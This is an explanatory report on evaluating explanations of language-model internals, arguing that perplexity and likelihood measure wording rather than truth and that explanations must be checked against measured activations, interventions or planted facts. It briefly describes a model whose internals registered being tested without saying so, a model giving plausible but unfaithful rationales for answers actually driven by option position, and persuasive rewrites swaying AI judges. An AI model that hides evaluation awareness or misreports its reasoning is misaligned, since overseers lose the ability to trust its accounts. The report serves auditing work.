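# Evaluating explanations of AI models against ground truth instead of language-model likelihood

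## Explanations of a model and what they can be checked against

A language model is a program that predicts and writes text. To answer a question, it computes long lists of numbers that people can't read directly. Researchers therefore use language models to put those numbers into words, and chatbots explain their own answers when users ask. These explanations are nearly always fluent, but some are false, and readers can't tell which ones from the fluency alone.

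Some measures of an explanation's quality score its wording, such as how convincing it is to a reader or how probable it is to a language model, which is what perplexity measures. Others compare the explanation with ground truth, meaning a fact about the explained model that somebody has measured or planted. The choice of measure matters when explanations are used to audit models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic used machine-written explanations in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Among other things, the auditors looked for cases where the model's internal numbers reflected that it was being tested but its output didn't mention it. A false explanation in such a case can lead auditors to investigate a problem that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

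### Tokens, activations and features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "She paid the cheque in at the", the token "bank" has a high probability and "moon" a low one. To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts the model so that it gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in its training text. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) credits this method, called next-token prediction, with the quality of the text that the GPT models produce. The method rewards good guesses about the next token rather than true statements about the model's own workings, which matters when a language model writes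 the explanation.

The model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each activation has about 4,000 entries.

Activations depend on context. The word "bank" starts from the same list of numbers in "central bank" and "river bank", as *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) points out, but the model's layers can then turn it into different activations. *ICA Lens* (2026) measured this in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The test paragraph used "bank" twice for a financial institution and twice for the edge of a river, and the method split the activation at each occurrence into labelled components. At layer 8, a component labelled "Financial" ranked first for both financial uses, and one labelled "Water" ranked first for one of the two river uses. "Financial" also appeared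 lower in the ranking for both river uses. The paper cautions that these components reflect the scene as a whole rather than a single river-bank feature.

A feature is something in the network whose strength researchers can measure as one number at any token of any text. It may be a neuron, which is a single unit of the network, or a direction, which is a fixed list of weights *v* the same length as the activation *h*. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) define the feature's activation as the inner product of *h* and *v*, which is the sum of each entry of *h* multiplied by the matching entry of *v*. If the sum is large at "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" and small elsewhere, "city names" is a reasonable description of the feature. Many of the directions researchers study come from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to rebuild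 each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary.

### What the explanations are about

The target model is the model being explained, and the explainer is whatever writes the explanation. One model can be both, as when a chatbot explains its own decision. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes several forms of such explanations: highlighted words in the input, a free-text rationale, or a chain of reasoning steps written before the answer. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, give an example that shows why these explanations need checking. A model had to say whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible. It chose option B, "plausible", and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the two options were swapped, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible",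 and explained that midfielders do not usually take throws. Each rationale sounds sensible on its own, but neither mentions the option's position, which is the only thing the two answers have in common.

A description of a feature makes a broader claim, because it applies to every text the target model might read. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write and score a short description of each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, while more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

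An explanation can also concern a single activation, the state of the network at one layer and one token. A verbalizer is an explainer that takes an activation as input and describes it in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and ran their verbalizer on the activation at the line break. The description mentioned a rabbit before Claude had written any of the second line, and Claude went on to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the components a sparse autoencoder finds are labeled later, by inspection, whereas a verbalizer describes the activation directly in English. Researchers can test a rule about a feature on any new text, but a statement about one activation concerns one token in one text, so there may be no second case to test it on.

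### Plausibility and faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Most later work relies on this distinction. An explanation can have either property without the other. Their main example is a separate text generator, trained on human-written explanations, that produces reasons for the decisions of an already trained model. The training examples show how people would justify such decisions but contain nothing about how the model reached them, so the generator's explanations tend to be plausible but are not guaranteed to be faithful. Much of what language models now write about themselves fits this description. Agarwal and colleagues argue that training on human text and then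 on human feedback makes models good at producing explanations that sound right, and that this may come at the expense of faithfulness.

An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may well be the worst kind. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning. The judge would have been more wary of an implausible explanation.

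Usefulness is not a substitute test either, as a thought experiment in the paper shows. Suppose a system explains its answers by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model arrived at its answers.

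Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines say that a test of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality, because people who could judge it would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The test should not use human-provided "gold" labels either, since these record what people think the model ought to do, and an explanation must also account for the model's mistakes. Jacovi and Goldberg also ask for degrees of faithfulness rather than a yes-or-no verdict. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes and therefore loses information, so a determined critic can always find some input on which it fails.

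Their definition of faithfulness concerns decisions, and a feature or a single activation is not a decision. This report therefore uses the word more broadly, to mean how accurately an explanation describes what the target model represents or does. But usage varies. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which studies explanations of activations, states that it does not use "faithfulness" to mean that an explanation describes what the model goes on to compute. A high faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which fact the test compared the explanation with.

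### Four kinds of ground truth

Jacovi and Goldberg thought that nobody could obtain correct answers to train or test against. This is still largely true of the full reasoning behind a decision. Sun writes, six years later, that a model's reasoning has no observable ground truth and that researchers work with proxies. But many narrower facts about a model can be measured, and an explanation that gets them wrong is wrong regardless of its other merits.

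**Measured activations.** Researchers run the target model on new texts, record how strongly the feature activates and compare the results with the description. Huang, Geiger and colleagues describe a strict version, which they call the observational mode, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. In this mode, the neuron should activate on every text that refers to the stated concept and on no others.

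**Measured effects of interventions.** Researchers change a model's input or internal activations and record what happens to the output. In one test, Li, Guo and colleagues run a model on "Paris is the capital of" and replace one internal activation with the corresponding activation from "Rome is the capital of". In another, they delete part of the input, such as a hint that the answer is B.

Researchers can check an explanation against a **planted fact**, a property they trained into the model themselves, so they know the right answer in advance. For example, *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it.

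**Facts about the input.** Anyone can compare an explanation with the text the target model was reading, because that text is on file. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their verbalizer, given an activation from a passage about a historical dynasty, might name a king the passage never mentions. A false, made-up detail like this is called a confabulation.

Checking an explanation against one of these facts does not check it against the others. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or might help to count sentences. The explanation "activates on full stops" would match every measured activation in either case, so only an intervention could show what the neuron does.

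Facts about the input have a different weakness. The auditor already has the text, so a verbalizer that only repeats it describes the input accurately but adds nothing about the target model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "privileged information" only for information that comes from the model's internals and nowhere else. In the paper's example, the input mentions a person called Alice and the verbalizer names her country of origin. The country may come from the target model's activation or from the verbalizer's own prior knowledge of Alice, since the verbalizer is also a language model. The answer is correct either way, so its correctness doesn't show where it came from.

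Some of the claims that auditors care about most cannot be checked against any of the four kinds of ground truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compare a description such as "this is a safety evaluation" with what the model believes, because nobody can observe the belief. As a weaker test, they changed the situation in ways that should make the belief more or less likely, for example by making a test scenario more realistic, and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly. They did, which is evidence for the descriptions if we assume that the changes to the situation also changed the belief.

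### Why a reference explanation is a weaker standard

Scoring a new explanation by its resemblance to a reference explanation, written by a person or another tool, compares two texts without checking either against the target model. Any error in the reference lowers the score of an explanation that avoids it. If a person wrote the reference from a general sense of what the model must be doing, the score measures agreement with that person's expectations, which is what Jacovi and Goldberg warn against.

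References from automatic tools are at least derived from the model's activations, but they are guesses too. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* describes explainers trained on the descriptions in Neuronpedia, a public collection of features and their labels. A language-model judge rated the similarity between the explainers' own descriptions and these references at about 76 out of 100. On a test of how well each description predicts the feature's measured activations, the references scored 43.3, while two versions of the explainer scored 45.1 and 45.6. The gap is small, but it is evidence against treating the references as the truth.

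A feature can also have more than one reference explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) uses a set of 49 features for which Neuronpedia holds 105 explanations. Of these features, 43 have two explanations each, five have three and one has four. A new explanation might match one of a feature's references but not another, even though the model is unchanged. A reference is best treated as another hypothesis about the feature, which needs the same test against measured activations as any other explanation.

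### An invented example: the riverbank feature

A small example, in which the feature, texts and values are all invented, lets us compare the measures on the same numbers. Activations range from 0 (not active) to 10 (very strongly active), the scale that the scoring model in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses for its predictions. For simplicity, each text has one value, the feature's highest activation on any token in the text.

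| Text | Subject | Invented wording | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | riverbank | "The canoe drifted towards the bank." | 8 |
| 2 | riverbank | "Willows lined the bank of the stream." | 7 |
| 3 | riverbank | "We fished from the muddy bank until dusk." | 9 |
| 4 | financial bank | "The bank raised its fees in March." | 0 |
| 5 | loan, without the word "bank" | "She repaid the loan two years early." | 0 |
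| 6 | weather | "Rain will clear from the west by noon." | 0 |

Three candidate descriptions compete to explain the feature:

- **A:** "mentions of banks and money"
- **B:** "the word 'bank' where it means the edge of a river"
- **C:** "any use of the word 'bank'"

A feature this tidy is a simplification, but a plausible one. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) looked at the strongest feature for the word "space" in each of two contexts. One feature favoured output tokens such as "flight" and "gravity", and the other favoured "Layout" and "vacated", so separate features can track separate senses of one word.

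The candidates differ in how much they cover, which is a common difficulty with real features too. EleutherAI, a research group, discusses a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad for it, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Texts 4 and 5 are included to show such differences in coverage. Text 4 contains the word "bank" but no river, so it is the only text on which B and C disagree. Text 5 is about money and doesn't contain the word "bank".

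## What perplexity and log-likelihood reward

The cheapest way to score an explanation is to measure how probable its wording is. Any language model can supply the number from the probabilities it gives to the tokens of the text. The log-likelihood of a text with *n* tokens is the sum of the natural logarithms of those probabilities:

log-likelihood = ln P(t₁) + ln P(t₂ | t₁) + … + ln P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

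Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so each logarithm is zero or negative, and a total closer to zero means a more probable text. The unit is the nat. A token with a probability of one half contributes −0.7 nats, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand contributes −6.9. Perplexity turns the sum into an average per token and then undoes the logarithm:

perplexity = exp(−log-likelihood / n)

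Frederick Jelinek and colleagues proposed perplexity in 1977 as a measure of how difficult a speech-recognition task is. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that at a perplexity of *k*, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among *k* equally likely options at every token. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1. The paper treats perplexity as a proxy for how conventional a text is, and warns that a model can assign very high probability to text that is factually wrong.

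### Scoring the riverbank descriptions

The scorer is the model that supplies the probabilities. Each word counts as one token, and so does the closing full stop. Description A of the riverbank feature, "mentions of banks and money", therefore has 6 tokens. Description B, shortened to "the word bank meaning the edge of a river", has 10. The feature and the probabilities below are invented.

| | A: banks and money | B: the edge of a river |
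|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 6 | 10 |
| Average per token | −2.0 nats | −3.2 nats |
| Log-likelihood | −12.0 nats | −32.0 nats |
| Perplexity | 7.4 | 24.5 |
| Matches the measured activations | no | yes |

A scores better on both measures. Its log-likelihood is 20 nats higher than B's, which makes its wording nearly 500 million times as probable. But A is false, because it implies that the feature activates strongly on text 4, about a bank's fees, and text 5, about a loan, and the measured activation was 0 on both.

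### What moves the score

One rare word can change the result. If a word that scores −8.0 nats replaces "money", which scored −2.0, A's average drops to −3.0 and its perplexity rises from 7.4 to 20.1. Specific descriptions need unexpected words more often than generic ones do, because a claim a reader could have guessed isn't very specific. A vague phrase such as "words in a sentence" gets only a small penalty but gives almost no information about the feature.

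Repetition has the opposite effect. Suppose an explainer writes B twice, and the scorer, with the first copy in view, gives each token of the second copy −0.1 nats. The total is now −33.0 nats over 20 tokens, which is an average of −1.65 and a perplexity of 5.2. B now beats A, although it makes exactly the same claim as before. (The log-likelihood, which is a sum, got slightly worse.)

In real text too, repetitive output can have lower perplexity than a good sentence. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, studied methods for making a language model write about a chosen concept, such as carrots. Among five sample outputs, the one with the lowest perplexity, 4.29, just repeats "carrots are carrot" until it ends. The one with the highest, 50.31, is a good sentence, "What is the sound of the carrot?" "Carrot" is unusual after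 "the sound of the", and a short sentence gives the scoring model little context to predict from.

Across 48 combinations of model and method, Macocco and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0 between perplexity and fluency as rated by a language-model judge. The judge's ratings agreed fairly well with those of human raters, so errors by the judge probably don't fully explain the result. Low-perplexity text included both fluent writing and text that had collapsed into repetition, while some high-perplexity sentences were original and well written. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) also found that perplexity did not match coherence in text generated after changing a model's activations. The paper suggests that repetition may be the cause and advises readers not to give those perplexity results much weight.

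Perplexity also depends on the length of the text. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) compares two explanations of one credit decision, a plain list of factors and a connected narrative, and measures perplexity after each added sentence. The list opens with "The model predicts Good Credit Risk." and had a perplexity of 491 after that sentence. The narrative opens with the same claim, adding only the words "for this applicant", and had a perplexity of 118, about a quarter of the list's. By the sixth and last sentence, perplexity had fallen to 4.65 for the list and 15.10 for the narrative.

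Perplexity and log-likelihood depend on the model that computes them. A model trained mainly on financial news would assign A a high likelihood, and one trained on fishing magazines might assign B a higher likelihood than A, even though the feature is the same. General-purpose models also differ, partly because they split text into tokens differently, so a perplexity of 50 under GPT-2 can't be compared with one of 50 under Llama.

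### The argument from invariance

These effects could look like defects that a better scorer would fix. There is a more basic problem, which doesn't depend on the quality of the scorer:

1. The score depends only on the text of the explanation and on the scorer.
2. The same text can be true of one target and false of another.
3. The text therefore gets the same score in both cases, and the score cannot tell them apart.

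The formulas establish the first premise because they contain no activation or output of the target. For the second, suppose another feature has an activation of 8 on texts 4 and 5 and 0 on the other four. A is true of this feature and B is false, but their perplexities are still 7.4 and 24.5. Anyone who picks the description with the lower perplexity therefore picks A for both features and is right about only one. A different scorer might rank B first, but it would then be wrong about the new feature instead of the original one.

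The argument applies to every measure based only on the explanation's text, such as readability formulas, vocabulary counts, and a reader's impression of how convincing the text sounds.

This shows only that the score can't separate two cases in which the text is identical. Over a large collection of different texts, probable descriptions may still be true more often than improbable ones.

### Are true descriptions more probable on average?

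In some settings, false claims may often have higher perplexity than true ones, because language models have absorbed a great deal of information about the world. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) tested this in *How good is my story?* by replacing the assumptions in machine-written narratives that explain predictions with less reasonable ones. Perplexity fell in only five cases, and only slightly. But this was an idealized test, and they advise using an unexpectedly high perplexity as a reason to look more closely, never as the only measure.

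Whether an assumption is reasonable depends largely on facts about the world, and the scoring model was trained on text about the world. But that text contained nothing about what a particular feature in a particular network responds to, so the model can score claims about that feature only by what features are usually like.

Suppose that of 100 features that respond to "bank", 70 track finance and 30 track rivers. The finance explanation has the lower perplexity every time, so choosing by perplexity gets the 70 finance features right and all 30 river features wrong. An auditor who wrote "finance" a hundred times without running the model would do as well. The errors also fall on the unexpected features, which are likely to be the ones that matter in an audit.

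### Could the target score its own explanations?

If the target model is also the scorer, the score does depend on the target, so the first premise no longer rules out a connection between the score and the truth. But the same problem arises if the riverbank feature and the finance feature belong to one network. The network assigns a single probability to the wording of A, even though A is true of one feature and false of the other.

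The scorer would need to know which feature the explanation describes, for instance by seeing texts on which that feature was active. A likelihood conditioned on such evidence is a different measure from the likelihood of the explanation alone.

A model tends to write text that it finds probable, so a chatbot will tend to give good scores to its own explanations of its answers, including the false ones. This is a problem for self-scoring even though these explanations seem better suited to it, because they are about the whole model. In the throw-in example, the same model wrote both of the incompatible justifications for its choice of option B.

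Researchers who measure perplexity often avoid having a model score its own output, for practical reasons. Macocco and colleagues used a separate model because their interventions change the target model's probabilities in unknown ways, and *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* used a stronger model than the one it studied.

### Perplexity inside a score for explanations

Cedro and Martens know most of these objections and still build perplexity into a measure of explanation quality. They argue that explanations of a prediction should read as connected narratives rather than as lists of factors, and fluency is one of the properties they want to measure. Their Fluency-Diversity Rate is

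FDR = (Dist₂)² / ln(perplexity)

where Dist₂ is the share of two-word sequences in the text that are distinct. A higher rate is better. Perplexity is in the denominator because incoherent text tends to have a high perplexity, so the rate goes down. Dist₂ is there to catch the repetitive text that perplexity rewards, and squaring it makes the penalty for repetition steeper. The logarithm keeps the denominator from growing exponentially with the scorer's uncertainty, since ln(perplexity) is just the average number of nats per token with the sign reversed.

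The correction works as intended on the two credit explanations. The list has lower perplexity than the narrative but repeats itself more, with a Dist₂ of 0.62 against 0.92, so it gets a lower rate, 0.25 against 0.31.

Cedro and Martens also wrote a deliberately empty explanation to show that standard text measures can be gamed. It is full of sentences such as "the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction". Its perplexity is 17.37, not much above the narrative's 15.10, and its Dist₂ is 0.94. They don't report its Fluency-Diversity Rate, but the formula gives 0.31 for these two values, the same as for the narrative. The formula corrects for repetition but doesn't measure whether a text explains anything.

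Language-model likelihood also doesn't measure whether an explanation is true. The explanation methods in Cedro and Martens's study receive attributions, which are numbers for how strongly each input factor pushed the prediction up or down. For one 22-year-old loan applicant, one version of a method gave the applicant's youth as a reason for a higher risk rating, and another version of the same method gave it as a reason for a lower one. At least one of them misread the attributions. None of the seven measures that Cedro and Martens propose has a term for the attributions, so none can penalize the mistake directly. This is partly because the measures are meant to assess narrative form, and Cedro and Martens point to other work for checks against the attributions.

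Their benchmark also includes a case where the safer text happens to have lower perplexity. TalkToModel, which fills fixed sentence templates, had perplexities between 3.7 and 5.1 on the six datasets, while the methods that rely on a language model had perplexities between 7.1 and 22.7. The template text is safer because it copies the attributions, which leaves little room for invention. But its perplexity is low because the phrasing repeats, and it would be just as low with the wrong factors filled in.

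### A theorem about choosing between models

Macocco and colleagues conclude that perplexity is unreliable for judging individual texts but may be suitable for comparing models. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) show that it can fail at comparing models too. Their setting differs from scoring explanations because they know the correct output in advance and use perplexity to measure how well a model predicts it.

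The theorem concerns a simple task in which a model has to copy a string of zeros and ones. If the model copies at least one string of every length correctly and with complete certainty, then there are other strings that it copies wrongly, and its log-perplexity on them approaches zero, the best possible value, as they get longer. The result applies to a broad class of transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, and assumes that the model always outputs its most probable token.

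The proof starts, roughly, with a long string that the model copies correctly. If one bit is flipped and the string is long enough, the model's output probabilities barely change, because one bit is such a small part of the input. The model therefore writes out the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. The loss from that error is bounded, and perplexity averages it over the whole string, so with enough correct bits around it, the error almost disappears from the average. Veličković and colleagues tested this with a string of zeros and the same string ending in a one, on a small model they trained and on Google's Gemma 3 4B. The log-perplexities of the two strings converged, although the results for Gemma were noisy.

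They identify a further problem that has nothing to do with averaging over long texts. Consider a yes-or-no task, and a model that always has the same confidence *c* in its answer and is right in a share *a* of cases. Its log-perplexity is

−*a* ln(*c*) − (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *c*)

A model that is right 80% of the time with 80% confidence has a log-perplexity of 0.50. A model that is right 90% of the time with 99.9% confidence scores 0.69, which is worse, because its few errors are penalized so heavily. Choosing between them by perplexity would therefore favor the less accurate model. Perplexity can also improve when a model becomes less accurate. If a model's confidence rises from 60% to 80% while its accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, its log-perplexity improves from 0.55 to 0.43.

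How closely perplexity tracks correct answers depends on the data. Veličković and colleagues saved a model every 100 steps while it learned to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. On strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths it had trained on, log-perplexity and performance had a correlation of −0.94, so lower perplexity nearly always meant better answers. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the best-performing saved version had one of the worst perplexities.

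This doesn't prove anything about explanations, because the theorem is about evaluating a model on correct text, whereas an explanation score uses a fixed model to evaluate the text. But the point about averaging still applies. In a 100-token explanation, replacing a true word with a false one whose negative log-likelihood is 5 nats higher raises the average by 0.05 nats and the perplexity by about 5%. Changing a few words elsewhere could easily offset that increase.

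### Plausible explanations and judges

An evaluator can have a language model read the explanation and give a verdict, instead of calculating a probability. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how explanations affect such verdicts. Its 14 judges are models that can process images. Each judge received an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was right. For each image, question and answer, only the accompanying explanation changed.

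Cai and colleagues measured the explanations as well as the verdicts. They calculated perplexity with GPT-2 and used a separate model to estimate entailment, the probability that an explanation supports the proposed answer.

| Explanation | Perplexity | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Plain justification | 45.03 | 0.695 |
| Reasoning written together with the answer | 53.33 | 0.489 |
| Persuasive rewrite, by a writer model that saw the image | 60.15 | 0.595 |
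| Persuasive rewrite, by a writer model that saw only text | 59.05 | 0.597 |
| Reasoning borrowed from another question | 52.75 | 0.032 |
| Generic text that fits any question | 32.25 | 0.002 |

The four kinds of plausible explanation have perplexities between 45 and 60, and their ranking by perplexity doesn't match their ranking by entailment score. The generic text, which refers to "key visual elements" without naming one, has the lowest perplexity of all.

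The results for borrowed reasoning illustrate the invariance argument. These texts are ordinary reasoning from the same study, attached to the wrong question. Average perplexity hardly changes, from 53.33 to 52.75, because the wording is as probable as before, but the support for the answer almost disappears.

Entailment is more informative than perplexity here, but it doesn't measure truth either. The model that estimates it isn't given the image, so a fluent justification of a wrong answer can score highly.

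The judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average when they saw no explanation, 29.7% when they saw a plain justification, and 28.6% when they saw the reasoning written alongside the answer. Persuasive rewrites, which used techniques such as flattery and threats, lowered the rejection rate no further than the plain version. The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, with the rate falling from 23.3% to about 12%. The explanations therefore made them more willing to accept any answer, but didn't clearly change their average ability to tell right from wrong. The generic text and the borrowed reasoning made the judges slightly or much more inclined to reject answers. This means the judges were responding to content that appeared to support the answer, and smooth wording alone was not enough.

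Persuasive explanations made the judges less likely to reject wrong answers even on easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93.2% of the time on their own. Their rejection rate for wrong answers on these questions fell from 84% to 77%. But two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they had a plausible explanation to read.

All these judges could check the explanation against the image. When Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones for 11 judges, the ability to tell right from wrong fell in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and type of explanation. Similarly, a judge that rates a description of a feature from its text alone has no activations to compare it with, so it can only assess whether the description sounds like something a feature might do. The study did not test explanations of a model's internals, where the size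 of the effect may be different. But a better or more sceptical judge would still have this problem, because the text does not contain the missing information.

An evaluator who uses a judge should also count its mistakes on true and false explanations separately. In this study the judges accepted more wrong answers but also more correct ones. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

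### What likelihood is good for

Perplexity remains popular because computing it takes only one pass of a small model over the text. It also requires no reference explanation and no access to the target, so outsiders can use it to score explanations of commercial models whose activations they can't see. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek, 2026) lists it among the measures of text quality that work without a reference.

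Perplexity also rises when a text is damaged in ways that make it hard to read. When Cedro and Martens shuffled the sentences of the credit narrative, its perplexity rose from 15.10 to 22.89, and the list's from 4.65 to 6.49. Scrambled words or stray symbols would normally raise perplexity much more. This sensitivity is useful when an explainer learns by trial and error and might start writing in a code that no person can read. Some training methods for verbalizers include a likelihood penalty to prevent that.

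For finished explanations, perplexity is best used as a filter before any test of truth, with a threshold loose enough to let unusual but accurate descriptions through. It should be combined with a check for repetition, because repetitive text gets the best perplexity scores. In the experiments of Macocco and colleagues, the number of different words divided by the total number of words had a correlation of 0.81 with rated fluency, while perplexity had a correlation of 0. The carrot text that scored best on perplexity has 18 words but uses only three different ones.

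## Likelihood scores that use evidence from the model

One way to improve on perplexity is to add evidence from the target model, such as the texts on which a feature was active. Several published scores do this. They are easy to confuse with perplexity and with each other because they are also built from log-likelihoods.

### Four quantities called likelihood

Let *z* be an explanation and *E* some evidence from the target model. For the riverbank feature, *E* could be the six texts with their measured activations. At least four different probabilities go by the name "likelihood":

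| Name | The model sees | It gives a probability to |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | nothing | the explanation |
| Conditional likelihood | the evidence | the explanation |
| Evidence likelihood | the explanation | the evidence |
| Reference likelihood | the evidence | a reference explanation |

The prior, p(z), is the quantity behind perplexity. The conditional likelihood is p(z | E), and the evidence likelihood is p(E | z).

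The reference likelihood is the probability that an explainer gives to reference explanations. Developers train the explainer to raise this probability, using its negative logarithm as the loss. A low loss means that the explainer as a whole predicts the references well, but it does not evaluate any individual explanation the explainer later writes. The theorem of Veličković and colleagues concerns a likelihood of this type.

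### What follows from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule connects the other three quantities:

p(z | E) = p(E | z) p(z) / p(E)

Taking logarithms and moving the prior to the left-hand side gives

log p(z | E) − log p(z) = log p(E | z) − log p(E)

Each side equals the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the explanation and the evidence. The left side is how much the evidence raises the explanation's probability, and the right side is how much the explanation raises the evidence's probability. Since p(E) is the same for every explanation of a given feature, the explanation with the highest PMI also predicts the evidence best.

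Conditional likelihood can still favor an explanation because its wording is common. By Bayes' rule, it ranks explanations by log p(E | z) + log p(z), and common wording raises log p(z).

The riverbank descriptions show the difference. The prior values are the log-likelihoods from the perplexity example, and the conditional values are new. Both sets of values are invented.

| | A: banks and money | B: the edge of a river |
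|---|---|---|
| Log prior | −12 | −32 |
| Log conditional likelihood | −10 | −13 |
| PMI | 2 | 19 |

The evidence makes both descriptions more probable, but it raises B's log-likelihood by 17 nats more than A's. B started 20 nats behind, so A still has the higher conditional likelihood. B has the higher PMI, and the 17-nat difference means the evidence is about 24 million times as probable under B as under A.

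Bayesian reasoning normally keeps the prior, but p(z) can be discarded here because it measures only how common the wording is, not how often such descriptions are true. A prior based on the earlier split of 70 finance features to 30 river features would put the river description only 0.85 nats behind the finance one, and the evidence would easily outweigh that.

Pure PMI ignores how common each type of feature is, which matters when the evidence is weak. It also doesn't penalize overfitting. A "description" that lists all six texts with their activations predicts the evidence perfectly, so no other explanation can have a higher PMI, but it is useless for a seventh text. The remedy for overfitting is to score explanations on evidence that the explainer hasn't seen, as Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) recommend in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*.

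A compromise is to subtract only part of the prior:

weighted PMI = log p(z | E) − λ log p(z)

This score is the conditional likelihood when λ = 0 and PMI when λ = 1. In the example, A scores −10 + 12λ and B scores −13 + 32λ, so B scores higher once λ exceeds 0.15.

### MILAN

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach to describe neurons in image models. Its method, MILAN, represents each neuron by the 15 images that activate it most strongly, with the active regions marked. It then searches for the description whose PMI with those images is highest. One neuron in the paper activates on grass near animals but not on grass alone.

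The method estimates the terms on the left side of the identity with an image-captioning network for p(z | E) and a small language model for p(z). Hernandez and colleagues trained both on about 60,000 descriptions of the image regions for some 20,000 neurons, with three people describing each neuron's regions.

Pure PMI tended to produce disfluent text, because subtracting the full prior discourages common words such as "the". Hernandez and colleagues therefore set λ to 0.2 and considered only the 50 candidates found by a search with the captioning network. In the riverbank example, a weight of 0.2 is just enough for B to win, with a score of −6.6 against A's −7.6. But because the score still contains 80% of the prior, A would win if B's conditional value were −15 instead of −13, even though B's PMI would still be 17 against A's 2.

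A test of the objective compared MILAN with a version that used only the conditional likelihood. The BERTScores below measure how similar each version's descriptions were to the human descriptions, on networks left out of the training data.

| Network and training images | Conditional likelihood | Weighted PMI |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, objects | .34 | .38 |
| AlexNet, scenes | .31 | .37 |
| ResNet, objects | .27 | .35 |
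| ResNet, scenes | .30 | .31 |

Weighted PMI did better on all four networks, though the gain on the last one was tiny. The human annotators had described the same strongly activating images that MILAN used, so the comparison doesn't test the descriptions on other images. Hernandez and colleagues call these experiments a sanity check rather than direct evidence that MILAN is reliable.

A later test against measured activations was less favourable. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) generated images from each description and checked whether they activated the neuron more strongly than ordinary images did. MILAN's average scores on six networks ranged from 0.44 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. The test may be somewhat unfair to MILAN, which often gave descriptions that an image generator can't draw well, such as "similar patterns" or "white areas".

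Still, PMI itself is probably not the cause. CLIP-Dissect, which Kopf and colleagues list as optimizing a variant of weighted PMI, averaged between 0.78 and 0.95 on the same networks. It chooses from a fixed list of words and uses a different model to match them to images. MILAN's learned models, or the large share of the prior left in its score, are more likely causes, but the study did not separate their effects.

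### Surprisal scoring

The right side of the identity leads to a different method, surprisal scoring, which Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. It is based on the idea that a good description of a feature should help a language model predict the texts that activate the feature.

The scorer, Llama 3.1 70B, reads the description and then a text, and gives the text a log-probability. It does the same with a placeholder description, "Various unrelated sentences", in place of the real one. The difference is the description's information value for that text:

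information value = log p(x | z) − log p(x | placeholder)

where *x* is the text. After repeating this for many activating and non-activating texts, the researchers compare every activating text with every non-activating one. The surprisal score is the share of pairs in which the activating text has the higher information value. A perfect description scores 1, and chance is 0.5.

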